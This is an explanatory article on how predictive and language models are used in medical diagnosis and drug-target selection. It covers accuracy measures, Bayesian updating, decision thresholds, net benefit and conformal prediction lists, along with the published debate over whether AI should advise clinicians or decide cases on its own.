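# Using Predictive Models in Diagnosis and Drug-Target Selection: When They Should Advise and When They May Decide

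## What predictive models produce and which decisions they feed

A predictive model in medicine is a computer program that takes data about a case (a blood result, a scan, a typed history, a gene sequence) and estimates something still unknown about it, such as whether a patient has a clot in her lung, whether she will need intensive care by tomorrow, or whether blocking a certain protein would slow a disease. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, in which a program adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) until its outputs fit a large set of past cases with known answers. Clinicians use the outputs in diagnosis, and both clinicians and researchers use them to pick a drug target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on.

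A model's output can narrow a decision by shortening the list of options and leaving the choice among them to a person or a further test, or it can settle the decision by fixing what happens without further human judgement on that case. Much of the disagreement about medical models is about which of these roles a given output is fit for, which depends partly on the type of output.

### Kinds of output

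The simplest output of a predictive model is a risk score, a number that indicates how likely a hidden or future event is. Hospitals use risk scores to watch for ward patients who are getting worse. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a Stanford-Harvard review of the field, describes a model that read continuous vital signs from a wearable device and predicted deterioration up to 8 to 24 hours before the hospital's standard alerts.

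Some models produce a yes/no label. IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, analyzes photographs of the retina and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. Most yes/no labels come from comparing a score with a cut-off that somebody chose, so two clinics could run the same model with different cut-offs and get different labels for the same eye.

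A marked image is a scan with something drawn on it, such as a mammogram with an outline around a suspicious spot. Most of the regulated products are in imaging. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 authorizations by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the end of 2025, including 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorizations from 2023 to 2025. Lee and Youn counted an updated version separately if it received a new authorization, and they note that an authorized device has not necessarily been adopted.

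Other models produce ranked lists of diagnoses. For example, a doctor enters fever, weight loss and a new heart murmur, and the program ranks infection of the heart valves first, with lymphoma and tuberculosis lower down. Without probabilities, the list doesn't show whether the first diagnosis is far more likely than the second or only slightly more likely.

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, produce written recommendations. A doctor who asks how to treat a urinary infection in a pregnant patient with a penicillin allergy gets a paragraph that names an antibiotic and a dose, perhaps with references. That paragraph combines several judgements (that this is an infection, that the allergy is real, that the drug is safe in pregnancy) and usually gives no probability for any of them.

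Outside the clinic, a researcher working on ulcerative colitis may feed genetic and tissue data into a model and get back a list of several hundred genes or proteins, ranked by how strongly the data link each one to the disease. The top entries go to a laboratory for testing, and nobody uses the list itself to decide how to treat a patient.

### Where an output enters a diagnosis

Diagnosis follows a sequence of steps, shown here with an invented patient. A 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department short of breath, ten days after a knee replacement. The triage nurse suspects something serious. The doctor lists the possible causes, called the differential diagnosis: a clot in the lung, pneumonia and heart failure. She orders a CT scan of the lung arteries and blood tests. The scan shows a clot, and she commits to that diagnosis by recording it and no longer looking for another. She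 then treats him with a blood thinner, which can itself cause dangerous bleeding.

A model's output can enter at any of these points. An alert on the vital signs could have raised the suspicion. A ranked list of possible diagnoses could have included the clot, and a risk score could have helped the doctor decide whether the patient needed the scan. Software could have marked the clot on the images. A language model could have proposed the drug and the dose.

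The harm an error does depends heavily on the stage at which it occurs. A false alarm at the stage of suspicion leads to an unnecessary test, which will usually expose the error. A false "all clear" at the same stage is much worse, because doctors don't scan patients they don't suspect of being ill. A false "yes" at the point of commitment leads directly to treatment. So a model with the same error rates throughout can be quite safe at one stage and hazardous at another.

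### Two meanings of choosing a drug target

People use the phrase "selecting a drug target" for two activities that share a vocabulary and not much else.

In drug discovery, a team of biologists, geneticists, chemists and data scientists at a company or university chooses a target, the molecule a new drug will act on, years before any patient takes the drug. They use a model's ranking to decide which candidates to investigate first. They then carry out target validation, using experiments and human evidence to establish whether acting on the target changes the disease. Practising clinicians have a smaller but important role. They supply tissue samples and records with reliable diagnoses, know which patients most need new treatments, and later run the trials.

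In treatment, a doctor chooses among existing drugs, looking for one whose target matches a particular patient's disease. For example, a laboratory sequences a lung tumour, and software sorts through the mutations and finds one in EGFR, the gene for a receptor that drives some lung cancers and that several approved drugs block. The oncologist decides with the patient whether to use one of those drugs, often after a meeting with pathologists and geneticists called a molecular tumour board. The decision takes effect within days or weeks. A bad match means that a sick person takes the wrong drug and loses time on the right one, whereas a bad choice of target in drug discovery wastes money and years, and experiments have a fair chance of exposing it along the way.

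### The measures of accuracy

Evaluators measure a model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with a reference standard, the best available way to determine the truth, such as a biopsy or a period of follow-up. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "yes" | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Label "no" | 10 | 810 | 820 |
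| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who get a "yes": 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease who get a "no": 810 of 900, also 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of "yes" labels that are right (90 of 180, or 50%), and negative predictive value is the share of "no" labels that are right (810 of 820, or about 99%).
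- The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the condition.

The model in this table can fairly be described as 90% accurate, but half of its positive results are false. Its predictive values also depend on how common the disease is, so values from one clinic do not apply at another where the disease is more or less common.

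A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every risk estimate from a well-calibrated model were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 20% would get an estimate of 10%. A doctor who orders a scan at 15% or above would then send him home without one. A high AUC is therefore enough for putting patients in a queue, but not for decisions that depend on the risk estimate itself.

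### Degrees of delegation

Clinicians hand over work to models to varying degrees. At the low end, a doctor consults the model as she would a textbook, by typing in a question and reading the answer. The model produces no output unless she asks.

At the next level, the model gives a second opinion after the clinician has formed a view. Handler gives two examples, which differ in whether the clinician or the system starts the exchange. In Germany, radiologists who could consult an AI system when they wished detected more breast cancers without raising more false alarms. In Kenya, the clinic operator Penda Health worked with OpenAI on a system that reviewed urgent-care visits in the background, and diagnostic and treatment errors fell. The difference matters because a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help.

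When a model is the first reader, its output comes before the doctor's review. Stroke software, for example, can flag a blocked artery on a brain scan before any doctor has opened the images. The doctor still reviews every case, but she starts from the flag, so she has no independent view to compare with the output.

At the next level, the model's output sorts cases and determines, for example, which scan a radiologist opens first or whether a mammogram gets one human reader or two. At the highest level, the model is autonomous, and its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. IDx-DR works this way, and a clinic with no eye doctor can run it.

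Reference, second opinion and first reader are all forms of decision support, in which the model advises and a clinician decides. In autonomous use, the model decides the case. Sorting changes only the waiting times if a person still reads every case, but it lets the model decide any cases at the bottom of the queue that no one reads. Many sorting schemes therefore include deferral, a rule that sends cases with uncertain predictions to a clinician.

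Patients seem to draw the line at AI making decisions without a doctor's review. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults in which 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it. Only 9% would want it to make medical decisions with no doctor's review.

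### Models that stay fixed and models that change

A locked model keeps the same parameters until its developer releases a new version, so it usually returns the same result when given the same scan twice. A periodically retrained model is a series of locked models. The developer refits it on new data, perhaps every few months, and someone can test each version before it goes live. A continually learning model changes its parameters during use, so it can differ slightly between Monday and Friday of the same week.

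A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A hospital that checked a locked model in March knows it is running the same model in June, though the model's performance may still drift as patients and practice change. A continually learning model has no fixed version to check, so the hospital has to monitor how the model changes. Regulators have begun to allow for changes that manufacturers plan in advance. Lee and Youn mention the FDA's 2024 Predetermined Change Control Plan framework, which aims to make authorization easier for adaptive algorithms, but they add that nobody has yet measured its effect on authorizations.

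### From Ledley and Lusted to current use

*Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis*, published by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted in 1959, laid the groundwork. It set out a mathematical model of diagnosis and proposed that doctors use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In 1972 F. T. de Dombal reported a program for acute abdominal pain that reached the right diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw the patient. Broader systems such as INTERNIST-1 at Pittsburgh and DXplain at Massachusetts General Hospital followed, but they changed everyday practice very little, partly because doctors had to recognise that they needed help and then find time to type in the findings. Machine learning removed some of that burden. From the 2000s hospitals began to run models inside the electronic health record, which already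 held the data, and neural networks, layered programs that learn patterns from examples, became good at reading images. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI system to receive FDA authorization. Language models have dominated the discussion since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Estimates of how many clinicians use such tools in 2026 depend heavily on how the question is worded. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians had at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Its headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. Thompson reports that 89% of US clinicians had used AI for work at least once in the past year. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that more than half of physicians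 told Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, that they use AI daily. Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) found a lower figure worldwide, with 49% of doctors and nurses using AI for work. The survey reached over 2,700 clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*. Among the AI users, 56% used general-purpose tools frequently or always, compared with 34% for tools made for clinical work.

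"AI" in these surveys also covers software that drafts notes and letters, so the breakdown by task is more informative than the totals. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17% used it for assistive diagnosis. The pattern is similar among British general practitioners. Of the 597 who named their tasks in Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 57% used AI for documentation and 28% used it to support clinical decisions. All these figures depend on what clinicians remember and recognise as AI, so they probably undercount the risk scores that run inside the health record without anyone opening them.

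Usage logs do not depend on memory, but they cover a single product. In October 2026, a team led from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published a study of OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians ask an AI system medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decision-making, particularly treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least likely to spot a wrong answer. Training has not kept up with this use. In the West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, one in five had received formal training on AI.

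## Turning a score into a shorter list of diagnoses

Before a doctor sees a model's output, she already has some idea of how likely the disease is. This estimate, the pre-test probability, reflects how common the disease is among similar patients and what she has learned from talking to and examining this one. The output should raise or lower her estimate, and she acts on the revised estimate, the post-test probability.

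### From a "yes" to a probability

How much an output should change the doctor's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the disease who get that output divided by the share of patients without the disease who get it. If a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, it gives a "yes" to 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9. It gives a "no" to 10% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it, so a "no" has a ratio of 1/9. An output with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups and should not change the doctor's estimate.

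Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 30% is odds of 30:70, or 3:7. The rule is then a single multiplication:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a general practice and a specialist clinic each run the invented model on 10,000 patients. The disease affects 1% of these patients at the general practice and 30% at the specialist clinic.

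| | General practice (1%) | Specialist clinic (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 3,000 |
| True positives | 90 | 2,700 |
| False negatives | 10 | 300 |
| False positives | 990 | 700 |
| True negatives | 8,910 | 6,300 |
| Chance that a "yes" is right | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Chance that a "no" is right | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Working in odds gives the same answers without the table. In the general practice, odds of 1:99 multiplied by 9 are 1:11, or one patient in 12. In the specialist clinic, odds of 3:7 multiplied by 9 are 27:7, or 79.4%.

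Most "yes" results in the general practice are false because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1. In 10,000 patients, a 10% error rate among the healthy produces 990 false alarms. A "no" there leaves a risk of about 1 in 900, which is low enough to rule out most diseases. In the specialist clinic, a "no" leaves a risk of 1 in 22, and few doctors would send a patient home with that chance of a clot in the lung. The same result from the same model can therefore be enough to rule out a disease in one clinic but not in another.

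A doctor who can see the underlying score can estimate the risk more accurately, because a score far above the cut-off is stronger evidence than one just over it. If 30% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones scored above 0.9, a score in that range would have a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise the risk in the general practice from 1% to 23%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both clinics, but they often differ because patients in general practice tend to have earlier and milder disease, which is harder to detect.

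### When the probability is high enough to act

A probability doesn't tell the doctor what to do until she has compared it with a threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to set one in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In the simplest case she can only treat or not treat. Call the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease B, and the harm of treating one who does not H. At a probability p, treatment does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as saying:

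p > H / (H + B)

If missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary procedure, for example, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Doctors seldom think in terms of a threshold risk, but *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests a way to find one. A urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The guide also shows how the threshold depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The benefit equals the harm for patients whose risk is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

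Usually the doctor can also order another test, which creates two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the test would do more harm than good, so she neither tests nor treats. Above the test-treatment threshold, the disease is so likely that she should treat without waiting for a test. She tests only when the probability lies between the two.

Suppose that doctors at both of the invented clinics would test further when a patient's risk is between 0.5% and 85%. In the general practice, every patient starts at 1% and would need the test. A "no" from the model lowers the risk to 0.1%, so the model spares 8,920 of the 10,000 patients a test but misses 10 cases. In the specialist clinic, a "no" leaves the risk at 4.5% and a "yes" raises it to 79.4%. Both figures fall between the thresholds, so every patient still needs the test and the model changes no decisions.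 If a safer treatment lowered the upper threshold to 60%, specialist-clinic patients with a "yes" would be treated without further testing, including 700 healthy people.

### Whether the model beats a simpler policy

A clinic could also ignore the model and treat everyone, or treat no one. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure in 2006, called net benefit, that puts all of these policies on one scale:

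net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

Here n is the number of patients and pt is the threshold probability. The last factor, pt/(1 − pt), converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10%, it is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

For the specialist clinic at a 10% threshold, the calculation is:

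- Treat patients with a "yes": 0.27 − 0.07 × 1/9 = 0.262
- Treat everyone: 0.30 − 0.70 × 1/9 = 0.222
- Treat no one: 0

The model is better by 0.04, which is equivalent to four more correctly treated patients per 100. When the usual policy is to treat everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as interventions avoided. The model spares 6,300 healthy patients from treatment and misses 300 ill ones. If each missed case counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, the misses offset 2,700 of the patients spared. The remaining 3,600 are equivalent to avoiding 36 unnecessary treatments per 100 patients without missing a case.

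If a doctor's treatment threshold is below 4.5%, treating everyone is better than following the model, because even a patient with a "no" has a risk above that threshold. Treating no one is better if her threshold is above 79.4%. In the general practice, treating the patients who get a "yes" would also be slightly worse than treating no one at the 10% threshold, since the model's net benefit there is 0.009 − 0.099 × 1/9, or −0.002. The model is still useful in that clinic for deciding who needs a further test, because the threshold for a test is usually much lower than for a treatment.

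### Lists of a fixed length and lists with a stated success rate

Most patients could have any of several diseases, and many models produce a ranked list of diagnoses. Evaluators usually score these lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. *HeartAgent* (2026), a study of an AI system for diagnosing heart disease, reports top-1 and top-3 accuracy. A top-three list has a fixed length, which is too long for a patient with an obvious diagnosis and may be too short for one with a puzzling diagnosis.

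Conformal prediction makes the list of diagnoses as long as it needs to be to contain the true one at a rate chosen in advance. Suppose a hospital wants the list to include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients with breathlessness. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records the developer did not use in training. For each patient, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher number means a worse prediction. It sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as its cut-off. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for finding this position. For n past patients and a target rate of 1 − α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

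If the 90th number is 0.93, each new patient's list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives a man 55% for pneumonia, 25% for a clot in the lung, 12% for heart failure, 5% for asthma and 3% for a tear in the aorta, his list has the first three.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the past patients, his own number is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible positions among theirs, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th. When that happens, his true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces longer lists. The method does need enough past patients. With a target of 99% and fewer than 99 past patients, the cutoff falls beyond the end of the row, and the list has to include every diagnosis.

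Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025), in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, trained a model on scans from 2,451 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to predict which of 63 genes causes a patient's inherited eye disease. They tested it on 1,299 other patients from Moorfields and from hospitals in Oxford, Liverpool, Bonn, Tokyo and São Paulo. The correct gene was among the model's top five predictions in 83.9% of cases. They then used 677 further Moorfields patients to build conformal lists intended to contain the correct gene in 90% of cases. The lists contained it in 90.5% of cases and had 8.1 genes on average.

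Narrowing 63 genes to about eight saves work for the geneticist who interprets the patient's DNA test, and Pontikos and colleagues expect the model to guide genetic testing, not to replace it. Its accuracy depends on the patients, though. Top-five accuracy was 93.9% in São Paulo and 70.4% in Tokyo, mostly because different genes are common in the two places. The other hospitals also sent only patients whose disease came from one of the 63 genes. Researchers know of 281 genes that cause these diseases, and if a patient's fault is in a gene outside the 63, the model's list can't include the right one.

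Some evidence suggests that lists help doctors more than single answers do. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists heart tracings to read, along with either one suggested diagnosis or a set of them. Those who saw sets were more accurate, particularly among doctors with less than ten years' experience and on complex cases, where the gap was about half a standard deviation. The researchers simulated the advice instead of running a live system, so the result is about the format of the advice rather than any particular model.

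A list can also show that a case is unsettled when the model's first choice alone would not. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) compared models for classifying cancers and found that the conformal list contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the first choice was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the list contained three subtypes that differed in HER2, a protein that determines which drugs will work, so the natural next step was another laboratory test before any treatment.

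A figure like 79.7% means little without the length of the lists, because a long enough list always contains the answer. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, one version of the method, with a target of 95%, always included the correct grade of spinal canal narrowing because it listed all four grades. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with the opinions of several experts and found that the lists often included unlikely classes.

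When there are only two possible answers, such as benign and malignant, a list of both is no help. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) that a model could meet a 90% target by listing both answers for 90% of patients and giving a single wrong answer for the other 10%.

### What the stated rate leaves open

The 90% is an average over all patients and can hide large differences between groups of them. Mehrtens and colleagues built conformal lists for photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. The lists met their overall target, but they included the correct diagnosis more often than required for harmless moles and less often than required for melanoma, the opposite of what a dermatologist would want. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports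 a test on chest images with two classes, in which the overall rate was 90% but the rates for the two classes were 84.2% and 92%.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group of patients is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of data, and the rarest diseases have the least. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. It could certify a 5% limit for two of them overall, but a 1% limit for none. There were so few severe cases that even a model with no errors would not have passed.

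Separate cut-offs can also work less well than they first appear to. You et al. predicted deaths in intensive care using records from 82 hospitals, and set one cut-off for patients with a particular measurement and another for those without it. Across all hospitals combined, this brought the success rate in the worse-off group closer to the target. Within individual hospitals the improvement was smaller, and for one of the three models it disappeared, partly because the combined rate had averaged hospitals where the lists were right too seldom with hospitals where they were right too often.

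The 90% does not apply separately to lists with one diagnosis, just as it does not apply separately to melanoma, so a single diagnosis is not necessarily a near-certain answer. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* used standard conformal prediction to pick out brain tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene, and 9.6% of the cases it selected were wrong, against a limit of 5%. A hospital that wants to act on such cases without review needs a threshold set specifically for them.

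The guarantee also depends on the new patients coming from the same population as the old ones. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals. When they ran it on slides from two others, the lists fell short of their target. The lists also fell short on slides from the original hospitals after the researchers changed the proportion that contained tumour. A change in equipment or in how common the disease is can therefore break the guarantee. Resetting the cut-off with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

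*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a much more extreme case. Eniolade trained five models to detect kidney disease in 400 patients from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had it, and then tested them on 97 patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had it. The lists were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time but did so only 21% to 25% of the time. This was a deliberately harsh test on a small sample, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so it provides little evidence of how much worse a typical model would do in a new hospital. The failure should worry clinicians because it looked like confidence. One of the models gave every Boston patient a list with a single answer, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

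Even a list that meets its target is hard to use with the thresholds described earlier. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use such a list. A doctor who knows only that pneumonia, a clot and heart failure are on the list can't tell which have passed her threshold for testing or treatment. She needs a calibrated probability for each.

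### Errors in reading the output

Many models produce a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't one. All five of Eniolade's models ranked the Indian patients perfectly (AUC 1.00), but in Boston their predicted risks were off by around 70 percentage points on average.

A score can also be accurate as a probability in one place but not in another. If the invented model reported its result as a risk, it would correctly give 79.4% for a patient with a "yes" at the specialist clinic. In the general practice, the same "yes" means a risk of 8.3%, so a doctor who believed the 79.4% might treat a patient who most likely doesn't have the disease. Checking the model's calibration on local patients would reveal this error.

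Another error is to count the same finding twice. A calibrated risk score is already a post-test probability that takes the model's inputs into account. Suppose a model puts a woman's risk of a clot at 30%, partly because she had surgery last week, and her doctor then raises the estimate because of the surgery. If recent surgery has a likelihood ratio of 3 (again an invented figure), the doctor has turned odds of 3:7 into 9:7, and a risk of 30% into 56%. The doctor can properly adjust for findings the model did not use, such as a swollen calf that nobody has entered in the record, provided they are not just another sign of something it did use. To do this, the doctor has to know what the model's inputs are.

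The same thing happens when two models read one scan. If both results are positive and each has a likelihood ratio of 9, multiplying the ratios raises the patient's probability of disease from 30% to 97%. But if both models tend to mistake the same shadows for disease, the second positive result adds very little, and the true probability may be not far above the 79.4% that one positive result gives.

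The most dangerous error is probably to drop a diagnosis because it ranks low. A ranking shows how likely each disease is, but not how much harm missing it would do. The man with breathlessness had a 3% chance of a tear in his aorta, which put it last of five and left it off the conformal list. A torn aorta can kill within hours, and the blood thinner he would get for a clot could make the bleeding worse. If a doctor's threshold for testing for a tear is 1%, the man needs the test, while asthma at 5% can wait. So a doctor should compare the probability of each diagnosis with its own threshold instead of applying one cut-off to the whole list.

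A language model may leave the dangerous diagnosis off its list. Marc Succi and colleagues tested a range of models on clinical cases and published the results in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026), the models failed most often at producing a differential diagnosis and tended to settle on a single answer too early. Succi told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that they were often much stronger at the final diagnosis. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now old, so newer ones may do better. Still, a doctor using any of them would do well to write down the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss before she reads the model's list.

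## Deciding whether the model should advise or decide

The main US medical bodies want a clinician to make the final choice from a model's shortened list of diagnoses. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making", and the American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to make the same point. In August 2026, four authors disputed this position in the medical journal JAMA: Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla, and Neal's father, the investor Vinod Khosla. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* they argue that, for the thinking part of medicine, a model working alone is likely to give better care than a physician who uses one.

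### The argument for autonomy

The argument has three premises:

1. Language models already match or beat physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because models are improving quickly while physicians who rely on them may lose skill.
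3. Once a model is consistently more accurate than physicians at a task, a physician who reviews its output makes the result worse.

If all three are true, a hospital that requires review for such a task is harming its patients. Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarize the essay and describe the main studies behind the claim about the five tasks.

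| Task | Comparison | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Google's AMIE in 159 simulated consultations: favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Differential diagnosis | OpenAI's o3 on 377 complex cases, 20 internists on 302 of them: correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's diagnostic system on 56 difficult cases: correct diagnoses | About four times the physicians' rate, at 19.1% lower cost | |
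| Treatment | AMIE in simulated consultations: appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
| Chronic disease | Voice-based AI adjusting insulin in a 2023 randomized trial: median days to the best dose | 15 | More than 56 |

The margins are large, but some of the comparisons overstate the model's advantage. The physicians in Microsoft's study worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which they could use in a hospital. Only the insulin trial tested a model on patients under treatment, and adjusting one drug based on a blood sugar reading is much simpler than diagnosing an illness.

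The authors base their claim that review does harm on experiments that compared people, models and the two together. They explain the harm partly by algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The authors also cite chess as a precedent, because computers alone eventually overtook teams of people and computers. But chess favours their argument, since a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical model often has only what somebody typed into the record.

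The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

Two of the authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, Sharma wonders whether this is the strongest possible conflict of interest. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would like someone without a conflict to write a rebuttal to each essay. The conflict is a good reason to check the studies, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

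### The replies

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic task is not the same as practising medicine. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports his reply alongside a new AMA framework, which lists human connection and clinical judgement among a physician's lasting responsibilities. Whyte may well be right, but a physician can be essential to a patient's care as a whole and still add nothing to the reading of one test. His reply limits how much of medicine the conclusion covers, without showing that review improves any of the five tasks.

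A more damaging objection is that the studies mostly measured whether a model could name the right diagnosis in a written case, and success at that may not help patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points to decades of attempts to improve hospital care, in which doing better on a measurable process often failed to make patients better off. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports a similar point from the cardiologist Eric Topol, who said that without studies in real-world medicine, the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that only a few of the studies took place in real care. He says such studies are hard to run because there are no rules on liability, regulation and payment for AI that works alone.

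Written cases also leave out much of the work of diagnosis. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, a senior author of a study of emergency patients, said that models are very good at combining information a physician has already gathered and at taking a history by conversation. He said they are poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient or phoning other people to find out what happened.

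Some critics of letting models decide also have little faith in clinician review. In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to justify her decision in writing and faces blame for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review outputs like this one. *Clinician in the loop* argues that busy clinicians cannot reliably catch the errors of complex systems, and that relying on their review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter recounts that the legal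 scholar Michelle Mello raised the same worry about fairness, asking whether a physician should be the one sued when a model that was right the last 20 times goes wrong.

This argument doesn't support letting the model decide. If review is a weak safeguard, a doctor's sign-off doesn't make a model safe when it is too inaccurate to work alone.

### Experiments on people and models together

The best evidence that human review can do harm is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.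 A value of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

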